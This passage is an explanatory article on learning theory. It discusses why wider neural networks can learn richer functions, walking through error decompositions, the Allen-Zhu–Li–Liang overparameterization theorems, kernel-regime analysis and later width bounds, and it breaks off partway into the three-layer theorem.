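# Why Larger Neural Networks Can Learn Richer Target Functions

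## What it means for a larger network to learn a richer function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers in small automatic steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as house descriptions paired with sale prices. The network is useful if it also predicts prices well for houses outside that set. Engineers routinely train networks with far more parameters than the task seems to need, and making them larger still tends to lower the error on new data. Neural networks therefore often avoid one side of a trade-off that statisticians long expected, in which a function with too few parameters cannot fit the pattern in the data and one with too many also fits the noise.

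Researchers have several compatible explanations for this. One is that a larger network can learn a richer function, meaning that training can fit patterns a smaller network would miss.

### A two-layer network and its risk

The simplest network in which size can matter has one hidden layer. It takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}.$$

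Each term of the sum is a neuron. Neuron $i$ takes a weighted sum of the inputs, $\langle w_i,x\rangle$, adds an offset $b_i$, and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer adds up the neurons' outputs, weighted by $a_i$. The number of neurons, $m$, is the width. Each neuron has $d+2$ parameters, so a network with ten inputs and a thousand neurons has 12,000. With a single input, the network's graph is a line with at most $m$ bends.

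A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores the network's output against the correct label $y$, for instance by the squared difference. The average loss over the $N$ training samples is the training loss. The population risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, but it is the quantity that matters, and a test on held-out data estimates it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights and repeatedly picks a training sample $(x_t,y_t)$, or a small batch, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on it:

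$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla_W\,\ell\big(f(x_t;W_t),y_t\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Theorists often use SGD to train only the hidden weights $w_i$ and leave $a_i$ and $b_i$ at their random starting values to simplify the mathematics.

### Three sources of error

Some risk is unavoidable, because labels contain noise. Write $R^*$ for the lowest risk that any function at all can reach. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a trained network's excess over $R^*$ into three parts:

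$$R(f_{\text{trained}})-R^*=\underbrace{R(f_{\text{best}})-R^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{fit}})-R(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{trained}})-R(f_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{optimization}}$$

All three functions come from the same family, which here is the set of all networks of a given width. In this family, $f_{\text{best}}$ has the lowest population risk, $f_{\text{fit}}$ has the lowest training loss, and $f_{\text{trained}}$ is the function the algorithm returns. Approximation error comes from the limited family, estimation error from finite data, and optimization error from an imperfect search. Strictly, each error is an average over random draws of the training set. Bottou and Bousquet added optimization error, which matters on very large datasets because computing time runs out before the examples do.

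Suppose the noise sets $R^*$ at 0.10. The best ten-neuron network has a risk of 0.16, the ten-neuron network that fits the training data most closely has 0.19, and SGD returns one with 0.21. The excess risk is 0.11, made up of 0.06 for approximation, 0.03 for estimation and 0.02 for optimization. If a thousand-neuron network trained on the same data has a measured risk of 0.14, the excess has dropped to 0.04, but the measurement gives only the total. The wider family may contain a better function, SGD may have optimized better, or the closest fit to the training data may be nearer to the best function in the family. Most of the debate about why width helps is about which of these happened.

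### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

In one sense, a network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than the target function needs. Real data rarely come with a known target function, so theorists use a fixed "teacher" network as the target and train a "student" network on the labels it generates. *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (2020) uses this setup to define overparameterization relative to a known target.

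In the other sense, the network has more parameters than there are training samples. This sense has no agreed formal definition, according to *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), which lists three common versions: the parameters far outnumber the samples, the network can fit arbitrary labels on far more points than the sample contains, or its VC dimension far exceeds the sample size. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

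A student can be overparameterized relative to its teacher, to the number of training samples, or to both. For example, a teacher with three neurons, two inputs and no offsets has nine parameters, and a student with 200 such neurons has 600. Trained on 100,000 samples, the student is overparameterized relative to the teacher only. Trained on 50 samples, it is overparameterized relative to both. If the teacher instead has 5,000 neurons, the student trained on 50 samples is overparameterized relative to the sample size only.

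The error formula above is also harder to apply when a network has many more parameters than training samples. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that a single function has the lowest training loss. But such a network can usually fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and these fits differ on new inputs. The estimation error then depends on which fit SGD reaches, so estimation and optimization can no longer be treated separately.

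### Why classical theory expected extra neurons to hurt

A bigger family contains more functions. The more functions there are, the likelier it is that one of them matches the training sample by luck, and a procedure that hunts for the lowest training loss will tend to pick it. Classical bounds put a size on this worry. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, bounded the total squared error of a two-layer network with smooth S-shaped neurons by a sum of two terms, of order

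$$\frac{C^2}{m}+\frac{m\,d\,\log N}{N}.$$

The first term bounds the approximation error, and $C$ measures how rapidly the target oscillates. The second bounds the estimation error, and it grows in proportion to the width. With $C=1$, ten inputs, 100,000 samples and all hidden constants set to one (an illustration of the shape, not a prediction), the bound behaves like this:

| Width $m$ | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
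|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.151 | 1.152 |

The best width is about 30. At a thousand neurons the network still has only an eighth as many parameters as samples, but if the labels lie between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible squared error and is therefore vacuous.

A network can still generalize well when its bound is vacuous, because the bound covers the worst function in the family and SGD need not return one nearly that bad. In experiments, test error often follows the classical U-shaped curve up to the width at which the network can just fit every training sample, then falls again as the width keeps growing. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reproduces this pattern, known as double descent, using only polynomial fitting.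 Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of the number of parameters, so they can stay informative at any width if the weights stay small (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*).

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the "effective rank" of fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that a trained network uses. As width increased from 64 to 4,096, the total effective rank fell from 4,970 to 3,908. The wider network can represent far more functions, but the one it learned was about a fifth simpler by this measure.

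That result supports an alternative to the richer-function explanation. If wide networks learn simpler functions, they could outperform narrow ones through lower estimation error alone, without learning anything a narrow network could not. Both effects could occur at once.

### Richer targets within reach of SGD

*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) makes the richer-function explanation fairly precise. It considers a concept class, meaning a set of target functions, made up of small networks with smooth neurons. It proves that SGD on a sufficiently wide ReLU network reaches a population risk close to OPT, the lowest population risk of any function in the class. The required width depends on the size of the target networks, how complicated their neurons are and how close to OPT the risk must be.

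Now read that dependence backwards. Fix the width $m$ and ask which targets the theorem covers. Call the lowest risk among them $\mathrm{OPT}_m$. A larger $m$ covers every target that a smaller one did and some more besides, so $\mathrm{OPT}_m$ can only fall or stay where it is. The excess risk then splits in a different place:

$$R(f_{\text{trained}})-R^*=\big[\mathrm{OPT}_m-R^*\big]+\big[R(f_{\text{trained}})-\mathrm{OPT}_m\big].$$

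The first bracket is like an approximation error, except that it covers only the functions that training can match, not all the functions the network could express. Jiao and colleagues describe a related approach in recent theory, which compares the trained network with a deliberately constructed reference network rather than with the ideal fit to the data. To use invented numbers again, suppose a width of 1,000 brings five-neuron targets within reach, the best of which has a risk of 0.17, and a width of 100,000 brings fifty-neuron targets within reach, the best of which has a risk of 0.12. The guarantee on the trained network then improves by 0.05.

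The guarantee improves with width, but the trained network may not. Allen-Zhu and colleagues claim only to explain the benefit of width "to some extent". Their theorem gives a sufficient width, and a much narrower network might match the same fifty-neuron target equally well. Showing that width is responsible would require a target that the wide network learns and the narrow one does not. The benefit also depends on the data. If the labels are a simple function plus noise, a small concept class already contains the best answer, so a larger class cannot lower OPT.

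### A good network that training never finds

The universal approximation theorem shows that a two-layer network with enough neurons can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded, closed region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the theorem for any continuous neuron function that is not a polynomial. Wider networks can therefore express richer functions, and approximation error falls with width, but the theorem establishes only that these close approximations exist.

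Zhao's one-dimensional construction approximates a function $g$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with a staircase. It places breakpoints along the interval and gives each one a neuron that switches on there, with an output weight equal to the change in $g$ since the previous breakpoint. If $g$ never changes faster than 2 units per unit of input, about 200 steps keep the error below 0.01. But choosing these weights requires knowing $g$. SGD has only noisy samples and a random starting point, and the construction gives no reason to expect it to find the staircase.

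Training sometimes fails to find a good solution that the network can represent. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite an observation by Arora and co-workers that practitioners can often compress a large trained network into a much smaller one without loss, whereas training the smaller one from scratch gives worse results. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove that such failures can be severe. Under technical conditions on the starting weights, and with inputs spread evenly over a cube, they show that if three-layer networks cannot fit a target even slightly better than a trivial guess, gradient descent on a deep network of reasonable size cannot learn it either. One of their examples is a finely toothed sawtooth function that a deep network can represent exactly.

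*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the width, or number of neurons, needed to represent a target with the width needed to discover it. The target in its test case is the product of $k$ out of $D$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Anyone who knows which $k$ inputs matter can represent the product with a number of neurons that depends only on $k$. A learner that has to find those inputs from imprecise gradients needs a varied initial layer, and the variety it needs grows with $D$. For $k=3$ and fixed precision, doubling $D$ roughly quadruples it. More precise gradients, which require more samples, reduce the variety needed. In this case, the learner needs the extra neurons only to find the function.

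Finite data limit what can be learned, whatever the algorithm. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that, for some classes of functions that networks can approximate at a fast rate as they grow, no method using sampled values can match that rate across the whole class. With $d$ inputs, a tenfold cut in the error can require at least $10^d$ times as many samples. The result applies to the largest error anywhere in the input region, a much stricter standard than population risk, so it does not rule out good average performance.

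According to *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019), gradient descent can train a deep network efficiently when the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of samples. Earlier proofs required far larger networks. A proof that training works may establish only trainability, meaning that the network reaches a low training loss. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use "learnability" to mean trainability and generalization together, and both are needed to explain how larger networks learn richer functions.

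### Kernel regime and feature learning

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the hidden weights barely move. Any network has a linear approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0),$$

and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe settings in which the real network stays close to it throughout training. The formula is still curved in $x$ but linear in the weights, so training it is a form of linear regression on a fixed list of features, namely the entries of the gradient at $\theta_0$. The random starting weights settle that list before training begins. (The "kernel" is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists, which determines the result of least-squares training.) A starker version, random features, freezes the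 hidden neurons altogether and trains only the output layer. Theory is strong here: *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contains a proof that sufficiently wide deep ReLU networks lower their excess risk, as the data grow, at the best rate known for kernel methods. That is parity with kernel methods, though, not an advantage over them. Extra width in this regime supplies more features from the same random recipe, and no neuron turns toward the target.

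In feature learning, the neurons do change direction. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating an experiment of Chizat and co-workers, in which a 200-neuron student with two inputs learns from a three-neuron teacher. They vary only a constant that multiplies the student's output. When the constant is 0.1, the hidden weights grow a great deal and gather around the teacher's three directions. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls. The smaller the multiplier, the more the weights must change to have the same effect on the output. Both students had 200 neurons, so width alone does not determine whether a network learns features, and a claim that wider networks learn richer functions is incomplete unless it also specifies the scaling.

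## A two-layer network that competes with the best smaller target

Allen-Zhu and colleagues scale the network in their two-layer theorem so that it stays in the kernel regime. Training hardly moves any single hidden neuron, but the network still performs nearly as well as the best network in a fairly broad set of smaller ones. The proof therefore shows what extra neurons can contribute when none of them learns a feature.

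### The targets and the learner

The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs and labels, provided the inputs have length 1 and a last coordinate equal to $\tfrac12$. Any dataset can be made to fit by rescaling it and adding two coordinates. The loss must be convex in the network's output, and neither the loss nor its slope may change too fast. Cross-entropy meets these conditions, and so does squared error if the labels are bounded.

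The concept class contains functions with $k$ outputs (one for a house price, ten for a handwritten digit). Output $r$ is

$$f^*_r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a^*_{r,i}\;\phi_i\big(\langle w^*_{1,i},x\rangle\big)\,\langle w^*_{2,i},x\rangle .$$

The target has $p$ neurons. Each $\phi_i$ is a smooth function with a power series, such as a sine, an exponential or a low-degree polynomial. The vectors $w^*$ have length 1 and the $a^*$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. If $w^*_{2,i}$ points along the constant last coordinate for every $i$, the second factor is a constant and the target is an ordinary two-layer network. Otherwise the target can also multiply a nonlinear function of one direction by a linear function of another. Longer weights are allowed, but the extra length is moved into $\phi_i$, which makes the neuron more complex. For example, $\sin(3\langle w,x\rangle)$ is treated as $\phi(z)=\sin 3z$ with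 a weight vector of length 1.

The learner is the two-layer ReLU network from the previous section, with a separate set of output weights for each output. Its hidden weights and offsets start as random Gaussian numbers with variance $1/m$. Its output weights start as Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\varepsilon_a$, which is a little smaller than the error $\varepsilon$ the theorem allows. SGD then trains only the hidden weights, one sample at a time.

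### Two measures of complexity

How hard a smooth neuron is to learn depends on the coefficients in its power series, $\phi(z)=\sum_i c_i z^i$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues define two measures. One governs the number of samples and the other governs the width:

$$C_s(\phi)=C^*\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(i+1)^{1.75}\,|c_i|,\qquad C_\varepsilon(\phi)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\left[(C^*)^i+\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\sqrt{i}}\,C^*\right)^{i}\right]|c_i| .$$

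Here $C^*$ is a large constant, with a suggested value of $10^4$. For a target with several kinds of neuron, each measure is the largest of its values across those kinds. The sample measure $C_s$ weights a high power only a little more than a low one. The width measure $C_\varepsilon$ weights the $i$th power by at least $(C^*)^i$, so high powers increase the number of neurons required far more than the number of samples.

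The sum inside $C_s$ is easy to work out for a sine:

| Power of $z$ | Contribution for $\sin z$ | Contribution for $\sin 3z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.36 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 50.9 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 46.6 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 16.5 |
| 9 and above | 0.00 | 3.4 |
| Sum | 5.45 | 127.5 |

Tripling the frequency multiplies the measure by about 23, because $3^i$ at first grows faster than the factorials in the sine series. For $\sin 10z$ the sum is about 770,000.

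### The guarantee

Choose an error $\varepsilon$ smaller than $1/(pk\,C_s)$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold $M_0$, polynomial in $C_\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$, such that every network of width $m\ge M_0$ has the following property. After

$$T=\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{C_s^2\,k^3p^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

steps of SGD, with enough training samples, the population risk averaged over all the steps is at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$. (The tilde hides powers of $\log m$. The statement holds with high probability over the random start, and on average over the samples SGD happens to pick.) The sizes $p$ and $k$ do not appear in the threshold because $1/\varepsilon$ is already larger than $pk$.

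SGD uses one sample per step, so $T$ fresh samples are enough. SGD doesn't use the target itself, only labeled samples, and the bound holds against the best target in the class, even if that target fits the data badly.

The formula for $T$ does not contain the input dimension $d$ either, but $T$ can still depend on $d$ through $C_s$. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the projection $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. A target that varies noticeably then needs weights about $\sqrt d$ long, and for a polynomial of degree $r$ this puts a factor $d^{r/2}$ into $C_s$ and $d^r$ into $T$. Andoni and co-workers had earlier obtained the same $d^r$ for degree-$r$ polynomials, with a learner built from exponential neurons.

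### How random neurons add up to a smooth one

The proof starts by showing that a good network exists close to the random starting point, and the simplest target already contains the idea. Let the target be linear, $\langle w^*,x\rangle$. Draw a random Gaussian direction $w$ and call the neuron "on" at $x$ if $\langle w,x\rangle\ge0$. The directions that are on all lie on the same side as $x$, so their average points along $x$. In fact

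$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\mathbf 1\{\langle w,x\rangle\ge0\}\cdot\sqrt{2\pi}\,\langle w,w^*\rangle\Big]=\langle w^*,x\rangle .$$

The left side combines a random neuron's on/off pattern with a number that depends on the neuron and the target but not on $x$. An average over 10,000 random neurons is typically within 0.02 of the target.

The main lemma extends this to any smooth $\phi$. Give each neuron a random offset $b$ as well. Then there is a function $h$ for which

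$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{w,b}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\langle w,x\rangle+b\ge0\}\;h\big(\langle w,w^*\rangle,b\big)\Big]-\phi(\langle w^*,x\rangle)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every $x$ of length 1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues build $h$ one power at a time. For each $i$ they find a polynomial from a standard family, the Hermite polynomials, whose average against the on/off pattern equals $z^i$ times a known factor. Adding these up with the coefficients $c_i$ gives $h$, after a truncation that keeps rare large values under control.

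The two complexity measures come from this construction. The largest value of $h$ is at most $C_\varepsilon$, and the average of $h^2$ is at most $C_s^2$. An average needs many terms to be accurate if a few of them can be huge, so the number of neurons needed depends on the largest value. The typical value determines how far the weights have to move, which in turn determines the number of samples needed.

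To turn the average into an actual network, add to the hidden weights of neuron $j$ the change

$$\Delta w_j=\frac1m\cdot\frac{a_j}{\varepsilon_a^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}a^*_i\,h_i(w_j,b_j)\,w^*_{2,i}$$

For a single output, the output weight $a_j$ multiplies this change. Since $a_j^2/\varepsilon_a^2$ averages to 1, summing over the $m$ neurons reproduces the average in the lemma. The random starting weights also add some output, but it is of order $\varepsilon_a$ and does no harm. The output weights have to start so small only to limit this random output.

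Each neuron has to change by an amount of order $1/m$, while its starting weights are of order $1/\sqrt m$. The relative change is therefore of order $1/\sqrt m$, so making the network a hundred times wider cuts it to about a tenth. These small changes are each slightly aligned with the target, and together they add up to the target function.

### Why training finds it

A ReLU neuron flips between active and inactive at an input $x$ only if training changes its pre-activation there by more than the starting distance from zero. The starting values spread over a range of order $1/\sqrt m$, and SGD changes each by at most order $T/m$. With one output, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the fraction of neurons that flip is therefore at most of order $T/\sqrt m$. Since $T$ hardly depends on $m$, this fraction goes to zero as the network widens.

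If no neuron flips, the output is linear in the hidden weights. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, so there are no bad local minima where SGD could get stuck. The real network differs from this linear case only because a few neurons do flip, and the proof bounds their effect.

What remains is the textbook analysis of gradient descent on a convex function. Let $W^*$ be the collection of changes $\Delta w_j$ constructed above and let $G$ bound the size of the gradient. The average loss during training exceeds the loss at $W^*$ by at most about

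$$\frac{\|W^*\|^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta\,G^2}{2},\qquad\text{where}\quad \|W^*\|^2\lesssim\frac{k^2p^2C_s^2}{\varepsilon_a^2\,m},\quad G^2\lesssim k\,\varepsilon_a^2\,m .$$

The first term comes from the distance to travel and the second from the noisy steps. The best step size $\eta$ balances them and gives $\|W^*\|\,G/\sqrt T$, which is $\sqrt{k^3p^2C_s^2/T}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the step count in the theorem. As the network gets wider, the distance to the good solution shrinks by the same factor that the gradient grows, so $m$ cancels.

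### Why the samples depend on width only through a logarithm

With fresh data at every step, the calculation above already settles the number of samples. With a fixed training set of $N$ samples the proof also has to rule out overfitting, and for this it uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can match labels chosen by coin flips. The family here is not every network of width $m$. It contains only those networks that SGD can reach in $T$ steps, and in all of them each neuron lies within a distance of order $1/m$ of its starting point. The freedom of $m$ neurons that can each move by $1/m$ does not grow with $m$. The gap between training loss and population risk is then at most

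$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(k,p,\log m)\;C_s^2}{\varepsilon\sqrt N}.$$

This is how the theorem avoids the problem with Barron's bound from the previous section, whose estimation term grew in proportion to the width. The logarithm remains because the proof requires a bound on the largest of many random starting weights, and the largest of $m$ Gaussian numbers grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log m}$. Going from a thousand neurons to a million only doubles $\log m$.

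As written, the last formula requires $N$ to grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention a more complicated argument that reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as $T$, but they omit that argument for simplicity.

### What a richer target costs

The step bound $T$ is larger for richer targets. At the same $\varepsilon$, replacing $\sin z$ neurons with $\sin 3z$ neurons multiplies $C_s$ by 23.4 and $T$ by about 550, while using ten times as many target neurons multiplies $T$ by 100. Either change may lower OPT, by an amount that depends on the data.

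So extra width does not help on its own. In the invented example from the previous section, the best five-neuron target has a risk of 0.17 and the best fifty-neuron target has a risk of 0.12. With a fixed number of samples, the $\varepsilon$ in the bound grows in proportion to $p$, so if the data guarantee a risk within 0.01 of the five-neuron target's, they guarantee one only within 0.10 of the fifty-neuron target's. The guaranteed risks are then 0.18 and 0.22, and the smaller target gives the better bound however wide the network is. With a hundred times more data, the guaranteed risks fall to 0.171 and 0.13, and the larger target gives the better bound. The classical trade-off between too simple and too complex remains, but it concerns the size of the target rather than the width of the learner.

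The theorem can show how the requirements scale, but its constants are too large to predict the width or number of steps needed in practice. With $C^*=10^4$ and a target made of a single $\sin z$ neuron, $C_s$ is about 54,500, so the theorem applies only to $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00002. At that error the step bound is around $10^{19}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the width measure $C_\varepsilon$ exceeds $10^{4342}$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues still list the sine among the easy cases, because its width measure grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

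### Does this explain why width helps?

In the 2019 published version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer the richer-function argument from the previous section as an intuition for why overparameterization improves test error. The argument has some merit. Without a result of this kind, it would be unclear why a network with a billion spare parameters should generalize at all, let alone compete with the best small network. The argument is also consistent with earlier work showing that a sufficiently wide network can memorize random labels. No small target predicts such labels, so OPT is high and the guarantee is weak. When a small target fits the labels, even approximately, the same algorithm on the same network generalizes.

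The theorem, though, has weaknesses as an explanation of why width helps. It gives a width that is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and for any one target the bound stops improving once $m$ passes the threshold.

The theorem does not specify its polynomials, but the proof gives enough detail to reconstruct one of the width requirements. For a single output, the error from neurons that flip during training is of order $p^6C_s^6/(\varepsilon^4\sqrt m)$, up to logarithms. Pushing this below $\varepsilon$ takes a width of order $p^{12}C_s^{12}/\varepsilon^{10}$. Where this requirement is the binding one, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many neurons, and a network ten times wider can compete with targets that have only about 21% more neurons. Widening real networks would hardly be worthwhile if they gained this little, so either the analysis is very loose or the benefit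 of width mostly comes from somewhere else.

The theorem also does not cover ReLU targets efficiently, even though the learner is made of ReLU neurons, because the ReLU has a corner and therefore no power series. A smooth function can approximate it to within $\varepsilon$, but the complexity of that function is $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, so halving the error squares the bound. Some of this difficulty is real, and a later section covers a proof that methods with fixed features can fail to learn even one ReLU neuron. No analysis can make the bound polynomial in the length of the target's weights in general, unless a standard hardness assumption in computer science is false.

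The most important limit is the kernel regime. Since the on/off patterns stay as they were at the start, adding neurons only makes the network a better copy of the infinite-width kernel model. A kernel method could already learn any target that comes within reach as $m$ grows. The theorem can therefore help explain why a wide network beats a narrow one, but not why a network would beat a kernel method. For that, Allen-Zhu and colleagues rely on a separate theorem for three-layer networks, in which the patterns do change.

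### The same kind of guarantee with far fewer neurons

The suspicion that the width requirement is loose turned out to be correct, at least for classification. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, study a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and labels of $+1$ or $-1$. They assume that the infinite-width kernel model can separate the two classes with a margin $\gamma$, meaning that a classifier of unit size in that model gets every example right with at least $\gamma$ to spare. This amounts to assuming that the best target makes no mistakes. Their sufficient width is

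$$M=\frac{4096\,\lambda^2}{\gamma^6},\qquad \lambda=\frac{4}{\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $\varepsilon$ is the target training loss and $\delta$ sets the probability of failure.

The required width now depends on the sample size and the error only through logarithms. With 10,000 samples and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, halving the error raises the required width by about 12%, and multiplying the samples by 100 raises it by about 14%. The improvement comes partly from the logistic loss, which falls off exponentially once an example is classified correctly. To reduce the loss to $\varepsilon$, the weights only have to move a distance that grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and fewer neurons flip when the weights move less. Ji and Telgarsky also bound the total movement more tightly than earlier proofs did, which avoids a factor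 that would have grown with the number of steps.

A polylogarithmic width can still be very large. Even at the largest possible margin, $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the formula gives 2.2 billion neurons for the example above. $M$ also grows as $1/\gamma^8$, so halving $\gamma$ multiplies the width by 256. This style of proof cannot avoid some polynomial dependence on the margin, because Ji and Telgarsky show that a network that is too narrow for the margin may have starting features that cannot separate the data.

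In this theory, a harder target function still needs a wider network because its margin $\gamma$ is smaller. At a fixed margin, a larger dataset or a stricter error target hardly increases the required width. When the label depends on whether two of the inputs agree, the margin shrinks only as $1/\ln n$, so a modest width is enough as the dataset grows. With random labels, the margin can fall to about $1/\sqrt n$, and the width bound then grows as the fourth power of the sample size.

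Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, extend the result to networks with $L$ layers and drop the assumption that every example can be separated. Their version is closer in spirit to competing with a target. They compare the trained network with all linear approximations around the starting point whose weights lie within a radius $R/\sqrt m$ of it. A larger $R$ admits more functions, so the lowest loss in the class, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$, can only fall, and the price is a width that grows as a polynomial in $R$ and $L$. For SGD the expected test error is at most

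$$\frac{8L^2R^2}{n}+\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}+24\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} .$$

Increasing the radius tenfold requires a hundred times as many samples, just as increasing the number of neurons tenfold did in the 2018 theorem. The factor of 24 is a weakness. If the best reference function has a loss of 0.05, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, whereas Allen-Zhu and colleagues get within a small additive error of OPT even when OPT is large. The guarantee for the narrower network is therefore useful only when some reference function fits the data almost perfectly.

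### Rates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has focused on how fast the error falls with more data. Ji and Telgarsky's bound for gradient descent on a fixed training set shrinks as $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of order $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$ for deep ReLU networks, again for data with a margin. A hundred times more data cuts the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. Lei and co-workers (2026) obtain the same $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ rate for two-layer networks. Apart from the depth factor $L^6$ in the deep-network bound, both results match the best rate known for support vector machines, the standard kernel classifiers.

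In the theorem behind this rate, which applies to the kernel regime, Li and colleagues compare the trained network with any reference network at a distance $D$ from the random starting weights. If the reference fits the training data almost perfectly, a width of order $L^{16}D^8$, up to logarithms, is sufficient. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the sufficient width by about 256. Data with margin $\gamma$ have a good reference at a distance of order $1/\gamma$, which also explains the $1/\gamma^8$ in Ji and Telgarsky's width. In this theory, richer functions are farther from the starting weights, and a wider network can move farther from those weights while its initial features still describe it.

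The depth factors have also come down. Chen and colleagues needed a width proportional to $L^{22}$, and Li and colleagues need $L^{16}$. For ten layers, the factor falls from $10^{22}$ to $10^{16}$, which is still impractically large.

### Controlling all three errors at once

All of these guarantees are relative to a reference class, so they bound the estimation and optimization errors but not the approximation error. If the kernel model cannot separate the data, or every smooth target fits badly, the bounds still hold but are of little use. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) criticize Chen and colleagues' analysis on this point in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* and bound all three errors together.

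Kohler and colleagues study regression with squared error. The target function has $d$ inputs and smoothness $s$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. Stone proved in 1982 that, with $n$ samples, no method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ over all such functions. Kohler and colleagues prove that gradient descent on an overparameterized deep network gets arbitrarily close to this exponent. Their result holds even if the samples depend on one another, as in a time series, provided the dependence decays exponentially.

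With $s=2$ and four inputs, the exponent is $\tfrac12$, so reducing the excess risk tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. With twenty inputs, the exponent is $\tfrac16$, and the same reduction takes a million times as much data. If the twenty inputs lie on a four-dimensional surface, the exponent is again $\tfrac12$. This is an absolute guarantee, measured against the best possible risk $R^*$ rather than OPT.

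The network computes a weighted sum of the outputs of a huge number of small parallel subnetworks. Gradient descent updates every weight, but the inner weights that matter stay close to their random starting values, and the network learns mostly by adjusting its output weights. Kohler and colleagues remark that training the inner weights is not important in this line of work. The extra width supplies so many random candidates that some subnetworks start close to a good setting by chance.

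Luck of that kind takes a very large number of subnetworks, because every inner weight in a subnetwork has to start near a good value at the same time. That number is a power of the sample size $n$, and the exponent grows with the number of inner weights per subnetwork. In the easiest case, a function of one input with a limited slope, the exponent is 106, so a hundred samples require $10^{212}$ subnetworks.

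## A third layer and the larger class of targets it can learn

In the two-layer theorem, almost every hidden neuron keeps its initial on/off pattern. Allen-Zhu and colleagues drop that restriction in a second theorem, about a network with two hidden layers. They call it a three-layer network because they count the output weights as a layer. Training now moves the hidden weights far enough for the two hidden layers to work together, and the network can compete with a larger concept class.

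### Targets that multiply two nonlinear functions

In the learner, $m$ ReLU neurons read the input, a second layer of $m$ ReLU neurons reads the first, and the outputs read the second. SGD trains the first layer's weights $W$ and the second layer's weights $V$, while the output weights and offsets keep their random starting values. Output $r$ of a target function is

$$f^*_r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}a^*_{r,i}\;\Phi_i\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p_2}v^*_{1,i,j}\,\phi_{1,j}\big(\langle w^*_{1,j},x\rangle\big)\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p_2}v^*_{2,i,j}\,\phi_{2,j}\big(\langle w^*_{2,j},x\rangle\big)\Big).$$

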